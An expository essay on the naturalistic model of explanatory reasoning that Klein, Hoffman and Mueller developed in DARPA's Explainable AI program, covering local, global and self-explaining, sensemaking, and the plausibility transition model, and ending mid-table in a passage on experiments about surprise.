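# The naturalistic model of explanatory reasoning of Klein, Hoffman and Mueller

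## Where the model came from and what it is based on

The naturalistic model of explanatory reasoning is a psychological account of how people explain complicated things, especially machines, to one another and to themselves. The psychologists Gary Klein, Robert Hoffman and Shane Mueller developed it with several colleagues, largely within a research program that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. The model's central claim is that explaining is a process between people. It starts with a trigger, often a surprise. The explainer has to consider the learner's knowledge and perspective, and the process ends when the learner is satisfied.

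This departs from how most researchers had approached the subject, though it sounds close to common sense. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things to Others*, point out that earlier work had explored explanation as a set of statements and had paid less attention to explaining as an activity. One can judge whether a statement is true, complete and short enough by looking at the statement alone. An act of explaining is harder to judge that way, because the same sentence may work for one listener and fail for another. "The warning light came on because the night was cold" is enough for a driver who knows that tire pressure falls with temperature. A driver who doesn't know that still won't understand why the light came on, even though the statement is true.

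The model distinguishes several kinds of explaining. Suppose a car with automatic braking stops hard under a bridge on an empty road. A passenger who asks why it braked there wants *local* explaining, an account of why a person, device or AI system acted as it did in one case. A buyer who asks how the system detects obstacles, and which ones it tends to miss, wants *global* explaining, an account of how the thing works in general. The driver may wonder whether the bridge's shadow set off the brakes, and watch what happens at the next bridge. This is *self-explaining*, which means working out an explanation for oneself, with or without material from others. The driver ends up with a *mental model*, a working idea of how the system operates, when it fails and what it will do next.

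The terms "local" and "global" are older than the team's work. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) cite a 1992 paper by Wick and Thompson for these terms and add that people often reach a global understanding of a complex system through a mix of global and local material. Their discussion of self-explaining draws on educational research, particularly a 1989 study by Chi and colleagues, which showed that explaining things to oneself can be an important way to learn.

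### Naturalistic research and the three authors

"Naturalistic" refers to studying how people think in real tasks and settings instead of in controlled laboratory tasks, as psychologists in the naturalistic decision-making movement have done since 1989. A researcher who reconstructs how a fire commander assessed a burning building may learn things that no laboratory puzzle would reveal, but cannot run the fire again with one detail changed. The evidence for the model of explaining has the same realism and the same lack of experimental control.

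Klein helped to found the movement and is best known for the Recognition-Primed Decision model, according to which experienced people judge a situation by its similarity to ones they know and often act without comparing options. Hoffman, an experimental psychologist by training, works at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) on designing technology around the way people think at work. He had already tied naturalistic research to military problems. *Accomplishments of Naturalistic Decision Making Research and Applications to Emerging Defense Challenges*, a 572-page report he compiled, covers the field's origins, methods and results and includes the papers from its 2015 meeting. Mueller is a cognitive scientist at Michigan Technological University. In 2011, some years before DARPA took an interest in how people come to understand smart machines, he and Klein wrote about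 teaching people to use intelligent software. They argued for letting users try a tool, watch it succeed and fail, and learn the limits of what it can do.

### DARPA's Explainable AI program

DARPA formulated its Explainable AI program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. The program was a response to machine-learning systems that had become very capable but remained opaque to the people who had to rely on them. DARPA's August 2016 slides for prospective bidders listed six questions a user might ask an AI system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" The first of these calls for local explaining and the second mostly for global explaining, though the slides did not use those terms. The slides also set out two technical areas for bidders, "Explainable Learners" and "Psychological Model of Explanation",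 so the agency was asking for a psychological model as a separate product from the software.

The program started in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30. Eleven teams from universities and companies built AI systems meant to explain their outputs to users. Some systems were for sifting images and video, and others were for controlling autonomous vehicles. A separate team from IHMC, Michigan Tech and Klein's company, MacroCognition, studied the psychology of explanation. William Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, lists its members as Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and himself. Clancey had long experience with the expert systems and tutoring programs of the 1970s and 1980s, whose builders had faced many of the same difficulties.

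According to Gunning and Aha, the psychology team asked what must happen for a person to be satisfied with an attempt to explain how a complex system works or why it acted as it did in a given situation. By the time of their article, the team had formulated a naturalistic model of human explanatory reasoning and was still collecting and analyzing cases.

The team also advised the eleven developer teams on how to evaluate their explanations and helped the Naval Research Laboratory, the program's independent evaluator, prepare the framework for the first tests. For this work it drew a simpler diagram, in which the AI system gives a recommendation with an explanation, the explanation improves the user's mental model, and this leads to better performance and appropriate trust. (Appropriate trust means trusting a system where it is reliable and doubting it where it is not.) The diagram is easy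 to confuse with the naturalistic model because the same people produced both. However, the diagram is a plan for what to measure and starts with a machine giving an explanation, while the naturalistic model starts with a person who is puzzled.

### The order of the publications

The team first published its ideas as a series of essays in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. In *Explaining explanation, part 1*, Hoffman and Klein (2017) asked what an explanation is, how people explain things, and how intelligent systems might explain their own workings. In *Explaining explanation, part 2*, Hoffman, Mueller and Klein (2017) surveyed experiments on causal reasoning, stressed how varied its forms and purposes are, and argued that myths about it had driven work in philosophy, psychology and computing. Two more essays followed in 2018, one by Klein on what he called the causal landscape and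 one by a larger group on deep neural networks.

Hoffman, Klein and Mueller (2018) laid out their research plan in a September conference paper, *Explaining Explanation for "Explainable AI"*. The plan began with a literature review to prepare for the empirical work, which was to include a corpus of cases of "naturalistic explanation", models of the thinking involved, and measures for testing AI systems. The team had finished a first version of the review in February 2018 and issued a much larger one a year later. The model takes its name from another 2019 report, *Naturalistic Psychological Model of Explanatory Reasoning*, which, according to its subtitle, covers how people explain things "to others and to themselves".

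Klein, Hoffman and Mueller wrote the September 2021 journal article with E. Newsome. It covers explaining to others. The team developed the other half of the model separately, most fully in a 2023 article by Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*. Sensemaking is the effort to fit events into an account that makes sense, and to revise the account when they do not fit. The 2023 article is about how people judge whether an event could have come about as it did.

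### The literature review

The enlarged review is the broadest groundwork behind the model. Hoffman's October 2019 slides, *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, put its size at 591 references and "then 152 more", or 743 in all. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) give a somewhat different count in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, reporting nearly 200 added references. The bibliography fills about 60 pages. The review ranges from the philosophy of science through several branches of psychology to the engineering of decision aids.

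Several ideas in the review lead fairly directly to the view of explaining as an activity. Philosophers of science had treated explanation as deduction, as causal reasoning about mechanisms, as statistical inference, or as something relative to the purposes of the person asking. The review describes parts of this work as useful, but cites a 1992 paper by Johnson and Johnson for the view that accounts of *scientific* explanation are inadequate for explanation more broadly. In psychology, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo showed in 2016 that a learner's goals determine what counts as a good explanation.

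Research on conversation supports the same conclusion. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers follow unspoken rules, including ones about how much to say and what is relevant. Mueller and colleagues infer that if an explainer goes over something the learner already understands, the learner may take this as a sign that they have not understood it. An explainer therefore has to choose what to leave out, which requires some idea of what the learner knows. Explainers need what the psycholinguist Herbert Clark calls common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. Klein had already used this idea in 2005, in work with Feltovich, Bradshaw and Woods on team coordination, which requires members to build common ground, notice when it is breaking down and repair it.

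The idea of explaining as cooperation was not new either. The review credits Ford (1990) and Brézillon (1994) with early arguments that when an intelligent system explains something, it and the user are solving a problem together. The team could add a description, drawn from actual cases, of how the cooperation works. Hoffman said in his slides that builders of expert systems and tutoring programs had already addressed explainability and that the field had forgotten the lessons.

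I think a review like this lends some support to the separate strands of the model, since the experiments on learners' goals and the research on conversation come from people with no stake in it. But Mueller and colleagues call their review "necessarily selective", and they set out to make a compendium of key concepts. The figure of 743 shows how widely they read and should not be taken as a count of findings in the model's favor.

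### The 73 cases

The team's own evidence comes from an archival study of existing material. Klein and colleagues examined 73 cases of explaining, with a particular interest in those about the workings of complex systems or technologies. Descriptions of the corpus changed somewhat as the work went on. The 2018 conference paper refers to explanations of computational systems. A year later, Gunning and Aha described cases in which individuals "create or receive explanations of the workings of complex systems". The 2021 article describes the corpus most broadly, as cases of explaining, with complex systems as the special interest.

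The researchers developed two models from the 73 cases, one of local explaining, for when a device has done something surprising, and one of global explaining, for how a device works. They also concluded that people hold several mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens and what sort of explanation helps someone learn.

A collection like this is good for finding out what forms explaining takes, because a single well-documented case is enough to show that a form exists. It can also challenge mistaken beliefs that explaining always goes a certain way, since one counterexample refutes them. If similar steps keep turning up in a similar order, the researchers have a candidate sequence that someone else can test.

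The 73 cases are much less useful for estimating how common anything is. The team was especially interested in complex technology, so the mix of cases may not match everyday life, and episodes that leave a record are probably more striking than those that don't. Even a random sample of 73 would give only loose estimates. For a form that appeared in half the cases, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way at the 95% level, and a form that never appeared could still account for about 4% of all explaining.

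The split between local and global explaining also calls for caution, because the researchers had it in mind before they studied the cases. Their guiding question already covered both how a system works and how it behaves in a given situation, and the terms "local" and "global" had been in the literature since the 1990s. The cases may well show that the two kinds of explaining proceed differently, but they are weaker evidence that explaining naturally divides in two. The team later reported that the distinction is less clear in practice, since many of the global explanations in the corpus contained particular instances and many of the local ones contained generalizations. The corpus also can't independently test the model, because the team derived the two models from these cases.

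The largest gap is that the cases cannot show whether the model's steps cause learning. Even if explainers consistently find out what learners believe, then correct it, and the learners leave satisfied, those learners might have done as well with a good diagram and no conversation. To rule that out, researchers need a comparison group that goes without the step in question. They also need a better measure of success than satisfaction, because people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and Mueller, Veinott and colleagues warn that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding. This is awkward for the model, which treats the learner's satisfaction as the end of the process.

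Lamia Alam, a co-author of the *Principles* paper, ran an experiment in 2020 on explanations in a simulated AI system for medical diagnosis, varying what users received. According to Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, local justifications raised users' immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgments of how well they understood the system. This supports treating the two separately. But users' judgments of their own understanding are self-reports, and the study did not test the steps of the naturalistic model.

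Researchers could also check the proposed order of steps against recordings of people explaining things to each other. Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022), in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, assembled a corpus of 65 transcribed dialogues, starting from the similar premise that explainer and learner construct everyday explanations together. People who did not propose the steps could independently code the same turns and see whether they find the same sequence, though this would leave the question of cause open.

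## How people explain things to others: triggers, local explaining and global explaining

The local and global models that Klein and colleagues drew from their cases both describe explaining to someone else. Klein (2020) counts self-explaining as a third model in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, a memo listing methods and models for practitioners. Other papers by the team give more detail on what triggers the process and what the explanation contains.

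An invented example illustrates both models. A driver is on a clear motorway when her navigation app tells her to leave at the next junction. She asks her passenger, who has used the app for years, why it did that. A few minutes later, on a side road, she asks him how the app picks routes.

### What sets off an episode

The driver has followed dozens of the app's instructions without wanting a reason for any of them. According to Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, this is normal because people often don't need explanations, which become useful after a trigger such as a surprise or a violated expectation. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, made this one of twelve principles for developers of explainable AI (XAI). Some early XAI systems instead displayed a panel of "reasons" at all times. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues leave open whether such a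 panel hurts performance by taking up space.

Surprise is only one trigger. People also want explanations when they see something interesting or are struggling to reach a goal. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues list 14 questions that act as triggers and match each to what the user hopes to get from the answer. These are eight of them:

| The user's question | What the user wants from the answer |
| --- | --- |
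| What did it just do? | A feeling of sufficiency |
| Why didn't it do z? | Curiosity satisfied; trust and reliance |
| What would it have done if x was different? | Curiosity satisfied; trust and reliance |
| How does it work? | A feeling of satisfaction |
| What can't it do? | Trust and reliance |
| What will it do next? | Trust and reliance |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | Control |
| How do I avoid the failure modes? | Adaptation, or a work-around |

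The questions come from work on XAI systems, and Hoffman, Miller and colleagues say that similar ones came up in interviews with people who have a stake in such systems. The list is therefore limited to what people ask about machines. It leaves out questions about motives or loyalties, which someone puzzled by a colleague's decision might also ask.

A human explainer usually learns about the trigger by being asked, but a machine has to detect it some other way. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues concede that it may be hard for an algorithm to predict when an explanation would be timely and relevant, and they suggest letting users ask for explanations when they need them.

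### Local explaining

The driver expected to stay on the motorway and the app sent her off it. The passenger needs to know what she expected before he can give a useful explanation. Her question often implies this, because "why did it do that?" tends to mean "why did it do that instead of this?" Researchers call such questions contrastive. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) includes a study of what users ask about plans made by AI systems, and many of the local questions in it were contrastive. It also recounts an argument that these questions are easier to answer, because the explainer only has to show what differs between the two alternatives and can skip the full causal analysis. The passenger should talk about the road ahead if the driver means "why leave the motorway at all?", and about the junctions if she means "why this junction and not the next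 one?"

He also needs some idea of why her expectation failed. She may be missing a fact, such as a crash a few miles ahead. Or she may know about the crash but misunderstand the app, perhaps believing that it always takes the shortest route. She would look equally surprised in both cases, but telling her about the crash would help only in the first. This is a practical reason why Klein and colleagues insist on considering the learner's knowledge and perspective. In his 2019 slides, Hoffman similarly wrote that a system needs a good model of the user's knowledge, experience, goals and context, and of the minimum information the user needs. The passenger can pick up much of this because he is in the same car.

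The passenger is explaining a route he did not choose. Timothy Miller's review of the social science literature, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), points out that an agent explaining its own decision can be certain of the causes, while an agent explaining someone else's behavior may have to infer plausible causes from what it observes. The passenger sees a red line on the map and infers a traffic jam. He could be wrong, and the driver might be just as satisfied with a confident wrong answer as with a correct one.

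Next the passenger has to choose what to say. The route change had many causes: the crash, the traffic data, the app's settings, its method of calculating travel times, and the side road being open. Miller's review describes a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle in which people select which causes to give based on the purpose of the explanation. The driver wants to know whether to take the exit, so the passenger says, "There's a crash past the next bend," and leaves out the app's method of calculation.

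Short explanations can mislead, though. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) argues that when an explanation leaves out a link in the causal chain, the listener fills it in from general rules about similar situations, and may do so wrongly. Suppose the app never received a report of the crash and had only registered that phones on that stretch were moving slowly. The passenger's statement "there's a crash" is accurate, but the driver may form a mistaken mental model in which the app gets crash reports from the police. She would then trust it to warn her of a closure on an empty road, where it has no phones to measure and can't detect one.

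The episode ends when the driver is satisfied, and the explainer has to find out whether she is. If she says "but the road's completely clear", he has to try again, perhaps by telling her that the queue starts where she can't see it. In the list of triggers, Hoffman, Miller and colleagues pair "What did it just do?" with a feeling of *sufficiency* and "How does it work?" with a feeling of *satisfaction*. They don't explain the difference, but the wording suggests that a local explanation can achieve less and still be enough. The driver only needs to know enough to decide whether to take the exit, which she can do without understanding how the app works.

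### Global explaining

Once she is on the side road, the driver wants to know how the app picks routes. A surprise prompted her general question, but people can ask such questions without being surprised. A new user may ask how a system works before it has done anything odd, and a trainer may need to know how it fails to teach others. The simple diagram used in DARPA's program was based on the assumption that users would get the general explanation early, while learning the task and the tool.

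Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues write in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) that global explanations refer to a system's mechanism, function or architecture and often use analogies. For the app, a global explanation would cover its parts and the causal links between them. The passenger might say that the app has a map with a travel time for every stretch of road, that it gets speeds from other drivers' phones, and that it adds up the times for each possible route. When phones slow down on the motorway, the time for that stretch goes up and the side road becomes the faster route.

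He could add an analogy, saying that the app works like a taxi dispatcher who hears from drivers all over town. This is easy to grasp but partly wrong, since a dispatcher would know *why* the traffic had stopped. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues accept that metaphors misrepresent a system to some degree. They also argue that only something as complex as the system itself could model it completely, so any explanation of a complex system has to simplify. A full and correct account would probably be useful mainly to developers. An explainer therefore has to decide what to distort or leave out for the particular learner.

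Explanations can also include examples, and the exit the driver has just taken is a good one. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues warn that examples picked at random may not help at all, while a good example helps the learner see a category or the boundary between two decisions. They compare a contrast to a scientific experiment, in which a researcher varies one thing and attributes any difference in the result to it. The contrast "If they'd cleared the crash, it would have kept us on the motorway" isolates the delay as the cause, whereas the driver would have to work that out from a list of ten recent routes.

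The passenger should also cover the app's limits. On a country lane with few phones, the app has little data, and it may miss a road that closed five minutes ago. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues call these limits the boundary conditions of a system and argue that people understand a system better when they learn where it stops being competent. But Hoffman, Miller and colleagues add that contrasts may help only someone who already knows roughly how the system usually behaves. Examples of failure can otherwise frustrate users and make them distrust the system, because failures are memorable. This implies that an explanation for beginners should cover normal operation before the exceptions.

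How much detail to include depends on the learner. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues report that experts may prefer less detail, presumably because they know enough about the causes in their field to connect the main points themselves. Non-experts may need the connections filled in, because a brief account could leave them with a set of unrelated facts.

The episode again ends when the learner is satisfied, but this stopping point is less definite than it is for a local question. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues say that the learner's sensemaking continues after an explanation is delivered. Users may return to an old case, try variations, or need a new explanation because a machine-learning system has changed since they learned about it. They may also be satisfied too early. One quick, informal check is to ask them to predict what the app would do if the crash were on a lane that hardly anyone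 uses. In their literature review, Mueller and colleagues consider prediction tasks combined with interviews a promising way to study people's mental models.

### Mistaken beliefs about explaining

Klein and colleagues concluded that several common beliefs about explaining are wrong. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues later described two corrections that came out of the case corpus. First, people deliberately try to make sense of a system, and they use whatever they are told about it in that effort. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues use the term "spoon feeding" for the view that leaves out this work and assumes a learner understands once given a good explanation. Second, people don't necessarily give local and global explanations separately.

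Hoffman, Miller and colleagues also draw on wider work in the field to reject some assumptions of early XAI research. Developers assumed that a text or image is an explanation in itself, so they could build one without knowing who would receive it. They also assumed that a system should always present its reasons, and they tended to treat explaining as a one-time event.

They also assumed that people would use the explanations they were given. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Gajos and Mamykina on judgments about nutrition as evidence against this assumption. Some participants saw an AI system's explanation without its recommendation, so they had to draw the conclusion themselves. These participants made better decisions and learned more than people who got only the recommendation or who got both. Gajos and Mamykina concluded that withholding the recommendation made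 people think harder.

That experiment is stronger evidence on this point than the corpus could provide, because it compared groups who received different material. It is less clear how widely people hold these beliefs. The evidence that developers held them comes mostly from the systems they built, and a permanent panel of reasons might result from a tight schedule as much as from a theory of explanation.

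### Whether the local and global split holds up

Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues call the distinction between local and global explanations convenient but "seductive". They conclude that the terms don't describe actual explanations well, because the two kinds were so often mixed in the cases.

The navigation case supports this. "There's a crash past the next bend" explains the exit only to someone who already knows that the app routes around delays. The passenger didn't mention this general fact about the app because he assumed the driver knew it. When he explained the app in general, he used the exit as his best example.

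Independent research has found similar mixing. In the studies behind *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), participants explained a self-driving car's actions in various traffic scenarios. Each prompt asked for one type of explanation, such as a plain description or a counterfactual (what would have happened if something had been different). Many participants mixed types anyway, and even the descriptions often included the car's purposes. These types are not the same as local and global, so the result doesn't test the team's claim directly, but it suggests that people don't keep to a researcher's categories even when asked to.

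I think the distinction between local and global explaining still holds as a distinction between questions. "Why did it leave the motorway?" and "How does it pick routes?" are different requests, even if good answers share material. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans* cites a 2002 classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that fits this reading. Three of their four types of explanatory question are contrastive and local, and the fourth, which has no contrast, comes from a wish to understand the properties of objects in general. The answer to a contrastive question can stop once it has explained the difference between the two alternatives. "How does it work?" has no such natural stopping point, so the learner's goals have to determine how far the explanation goes.

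The difference between local and global explaining also matters in practice. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues note that understanding how a system works may or may not be enough for a user who needs to know when it will make mistakes. Hoffman raised the reverse problem in 2019, complaining that XAI systems focused on local explanation and missed the core problem of reasoning flexibly with knowledge about the world. A driver could collect a hundred correct explanations of single exits and still be unable to predict when the app will fail.

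Some questions don't fit neatly into either local or global explaining. "What would it have done if x was different?" starts from one case, but the answer reveals part of a general rule. The two models therefore seem more useful for describing where an episode of explaining starts than for dividing episodes into two types, since a conversation can easily begin with one kind of question and end with the other.

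### Evidence from everyday explanations and dialogues

A 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues raises a problem for the advice to keep explanations short. They studied how people judge everyday explanations, using examples from websites including "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple accounts of complicated things. *Explainable agency* (2024) reports that people rated more complex explanations higher. Both the number of causal mechanisms and the length of an explanation predicted its rated quality, but simplicity, which philosophers often count as a virtue of explanations, did not.

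This supports a complaint by Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, who criticize XAI developers for starting from untested maxims such as "an explanation should be simple". It is less of a problem for the local model than it seems, because questions on such a forum tend to be about how things work in general, and readers may want several mechanisms. The driver deciding whether to take an exit has a question about one specific situation. *Explainable agency* also describes a rival idea from Lim and Oppenheimer, the complexity matching hypothesis, which holds that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. If so, people would want a one-sentence explanation of a single crash but several minutes of explanation for a routing system.

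Zemla and colleagues' result has another limit as evidence about how people explain things to others. The raters judged finished texts and couldn't interrupt to say "I know that part" or "what do you mean by that?" A writer who can't see the reader has good reason to include every mechanism the reader might not know. A passenger talking to a driver can start with one sentence and add more if the driver still looks puzzled. The ratings also measured how good people thought an explanation was, not what they learned from it.

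Recorded conversations match the team's subject more closely. The 65 dialogues that Wachsmuth and Alshomary published in 2022 come from a video series in which experts explain 13 topics, each to five people with different levels of knowledge. This keeps the topic constant while the learner changes, which was not systematically possible with the 73 cases. Annotators labelled each turn by topic, dialogue act and explanatory move, so the corpus treats the learner's turns as part of the explaining. The conversations are still staged, because the expert has agreed to explain a topic on camera and no device has just surprised anyone. The dialogues therefore bear mainly on global explaining and provide little evidence about the trigger that starts the local model.

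*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) agrees with Klein and colleagues on the central point that explaining is joint work, but gives the learner a larger part. It describes explaining as a social process in which the explainer and the learner build the explanation together over repeated exchanges, and argues that an account of understanding should include bodily interaction as well as thought. In the navigation case, the driver's "but the road's completely clear" would count as a contribution to the explanation, because the passenger learns from it which fact the driver is missing.

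## How people explain things to themselves: surprise, plausibility and revision

A driver who is alone when her navigation app sends her off the motorway has to work out the reason herself. The team's account of how people do this builds on an older theory of sensemaking, which Klein's company began developing for the US Army in 2001.

### The Data/Frame model

In *FOCUS* (2007), Sieck, Klein and colleagues define sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is the account a person already has of what is going on. According to *Misleading Ourselves* (2024), a paper on disinformation that summarizes the theory, a frame can be a story, a map, a script or a plan. The frame affects which data people notice, and the data affect which frame they adopt, so neither has to come first. Usually one or two early facts serve as anchors, suggesting a frame that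 then guides the search for more facts.

The model describes six activities, which people can move among in different orders. Suppose a driver believes she is heading north with a river on her left. While the landmarks fit this frame, she *elaborates* it by adding details. Then she sees the river on her right. She may *question* the frame, asking whether she missed a turn or whether that was really the river. She may *preserve* it by deciding that the water must be a tributary, which Sieck and colleagues call "bending the map". She may *compare* it with a rival frame, such as having turned south at the last roundabout. If she has no rival in mind, she can *seek* one by looking for road signs. Once she accepts that she is heading south, she *reframes* and reinterprets the earlier landmarks.

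The researchers built the first version of the model partly from 14 accounts of getting lost while driving, which staff at Klein's company supplied. They also gave 12 Army specialists in information operations a series of situation reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia, with several plots and some irrelevant messages mixed in. Both experts and novices looked for connections, even among the irrelevant messages. This fits a remark by Klein and his co-authors, repeated in *Misleading Ourselves*, that "people are explanation machines". The experts made more connections and were more likely to question the quality of the data. The researchers then checked the model against incidents involving fire commanders, neonatal nurses and naval crews, and expanded it from four activities to six.

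Sieck and colleagues concluded that an anomaly or uncertainty usually starts sensemaking, but their data support this only weakly. When they recoded what 11 of the specialists had said about the scenarios, about a third of the sensemaking statements counted as questioning the frame and nearly two thirds as elaborating it, and none described an anomaly. The coders worked from summaries that participants gave after reading several reports, so participants may have noticed anomalies earlier and dealt with them. Participants had also been asked to make sense of the reports, so they didn't need a surprise to start.

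### What makes a cause acceptable

The Data/Frame model describes when people revise an account, but leaves open what makes an account of an event acceptable. Hoffman, Klein and J. E. Miller took up part of this question in 2011, in work that included a study of how people interpret the causal reasoning in newspaper articles. From the research literature they drew three criteria for accepting something as the cause of an effect:

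- **Covariation.** The cause and the effect go together. The team's later summary describes this more narrowly, as the cause coming before the effect.
- **Reversibility.** The supposed cause could, at least in theory, have been otherwise.
- **Plausibility.** The supposed cause could have brought about the effect.

Earlier writers called the third criterion "propensity". Hoffman, Klein and Miller renamed it "plausibility" because propensity is a property of the cause, while plausibility depends on the person judging it. The change matters for self-explaining because two people with different knowledge can disagree about whether the same cause could have produced the effect.

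### The plausibility transition model

The team's model of self-explaining went through several versions. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, 2020) describes an early one from 2019, the "Plausibility Cycle", in which a surprise leads someone to build a story, find gaps in it, try to fill them and test the result. A version in a 2021 report centered on the "plausibility gap". The plausibility transition model, published in 2023, succeeded that version.

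Klein and colleagues define a plausibility judgment as gauging whether it makes sense that an event could have happened as it did. Other researchers had tied plausibility to logical consistency, the credibility of the source, or the number of scenarios a person can think of that fit a statement. In the 2023 model, plausibility depends on how easily someone can imagine one state of affairs leading to the next.

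The process starts when a person is surprised or wants to overcome ignorance. The person then draws on a *causal repertoire*, the kinds of causes that come to mind for such an event, and builds a story from a beginning state to the end state that needs explaining. For each transition, the person mentally simulates whether the known causes would produce the next state. The person continues the story if they would, and otherwise feels a mental strain, called the plausibility gap.

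People try to close a gap in their story by gathering more information, looking for flaws in the data that don't fit, making assumptions, or adding detail. They then judge whether the repair is itself plausible. If anomalies keep accumulating, explaining them away takes too much effort and people stop believing the whole story. They then look for another one or return to one they had dismissed.

In this model, people stop revising their explanation when the story feels plausible enough. Klein and colleagues use this to answer the finding that people overestimate how deeply they understand things. They argue that there is always another question to ask, so nobody can explain anything completely. That justifies stopping somewhere, but it doesn't show that people stop in the right place.

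### A worked example: Air France Flight 447

In June 2009 an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the ocean with 228 people on board. The crash was puzzling because trained pilots kept climbing when the plane was about to stall (lose lift from its wings).

The story begins with a normal flight on autopilot. Ice crystals form on the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switches off. This transition is easy to imagine, since the autopilot depends on knowing the plane's speed. Next, the pilot at the controls climbs steeply, which is harder to imagine because pilots know that a steep climb reduces speed. Klein and colleagues explain the climb by adding that the manufacturers had led crews to think the plane was too smart to stall, and that this junior pilot apparently didn't know its stall protection depended on working sensors.

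The tubes then seem to have cleared, and a stall warning sounded. The pilot kept climbing and the warning stopped, although the danger was growing. This is hard to follow for someone who assumes that alarms stop when danger passes, until they learn that the warning cut out at very low speeds, presumably so that it wouldn't sound while the plane was taxiing. This also explains the crew's confusion, because when the more experienced first officer correctly put the nose down, the plane gained speed and the warning that climbing had silenced came back.

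The example shows how one added fact or belief can make a baffling transition feel natural. It also shows that an explanation that fills the gap may be wrong. The pilot's false belief is inferred from the official French investigation and conversations with Nadine Sarter. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that other writers point to inadequate training, which would fill the same gap.

In another of their cases, from 1988, the captain of the USS *Vincennes* had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane preparing to attack. Neither story fitted all the data. According to Klein and colleagues, he rejected the airliner story because its misfits took more effort to explain away. His ship then shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian airliner. How strained each story seemed to him depended on the data he had and on what he found easy to imagine, and this led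 him to choose the wrong one.

A story is also usually a single chain, and Klein and colleagues warn that this form can miss explanations in which several causes intersect. Klein had proposed a remedy in his 2018 essay on the *causal landscape*. The explainer lists all the contributing causes, then picks out the few that had the most impact and would have been easiest to reverse. For Flight 447, the landscape would include the ice, the sensors, the design of the warning, the climb and the pilot's beliefs. An airline can't prevent ice crystals, but it can teach its pilots when the protection against stalling stops working. In the causal landscape, reversibility therefore helps people decide what to change, a practical use it lacks in the chain of transitions.

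### What the 23 cases can support

Klein and colleagues based the model on 23 of their 73 cases, chosen because they had more detail about people's reasoning and more reliable sources. Klein reviewed the 23 cases alone. He imagined himself as the protagonist of each, with only the information available at the time, and worked out a general model from the accounts.

Nobody checked whether a second reader would find the same transitions and gaps, although the Army study had used two independent coders for that purpose. The cases are also written accounts from books, magazines, newspapers and social media, whose writers were trying to explain something to readers, not to themselves. A journalist who has worked out why a plane crashed tends to leave out failed theories and present the rest as a sequence. Some of the model's story structure may therefore come from how people write about events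 rather than how they first figure them out.

### Abduction and a computational model

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this kind of reasoning *abduction*, which means forming a hypothesis that, if true, would make a surprising fact expected. Hoffman and colleagues collect Peirce's scattered remarks into five steps, whose result always remains tentative: observing something interesting or surprising, generating possible explanations, judging their plausibility, settling on one, and extending it through further inquiry.

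Most of Peirce's account matches the Data/Frame model. The main difference Hoffman and colleagues see is that Peirce's steps follow a sequence, whereas data and frames keep reshaping each other. They also question the usual definition of abduction as "inference to the best explanation", which implies that a person has several explanations in mind. Peirce wrote that a hypothesis can arrive in a flash. Among the team's cases, the captain of the *Vincennes* weighed two explanations, while the pilot of Flight 447 seems to have had only one.

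Mueller (2020), in *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treated self-explaining as learning over time and outlined a mathematical model with two levels. At the lower level, feedback gradually tunes a person's mental model. The driver might trust her navigation app a little less on country lanes each time it sends her to a closed road there. At the upper level, people deliberately build, rearrange and test their mental models. She might guess that the app relies on other drivers' phones and realize that this explains all the closed roads.

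Mueller's lower level draws on research into how people learn categories from feedback, and the upper level draws on a theory that represents learners by which pieces of knowledge they have mastered. The plausibility transition model has no counterpart to the lower level. It covers someone puzzling over an event, but not someone whose expectations shift slowly without any single surprise. Mueller's abstract describes the design but reports no test of it against people's learning.

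### Laboratory tests of surprise and inconsistency

The claim that surprise prompts people to explain things to themselves is easier to test than most of the model. Meadhbh Foster and Mark Keane, at University College Dublin, studied the link between surprise and explanation, and proposed that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. Losing a wallet is mildly surprising because there are familiar explanations, such as theft. Losing the belt you put on this morning is more surprising because hardly any explanations come to mind.

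Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, tested this with nine short stories, each with two possible endings. In one story, Rebecca goes for a swim at the beach and then notices that her skin has turned either red or turquoise. Before rating how surprising the ending was, half the participants wrote an explanation for it and the other half answered two simple questions about the story. The first experiment had 40 students and the second had 60, though the researchers excluded a few who didn't follow the instructions.

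| Average surprise, from 1 to 7 | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar kind of ending (red skin) | 3.92 | 4.51 |
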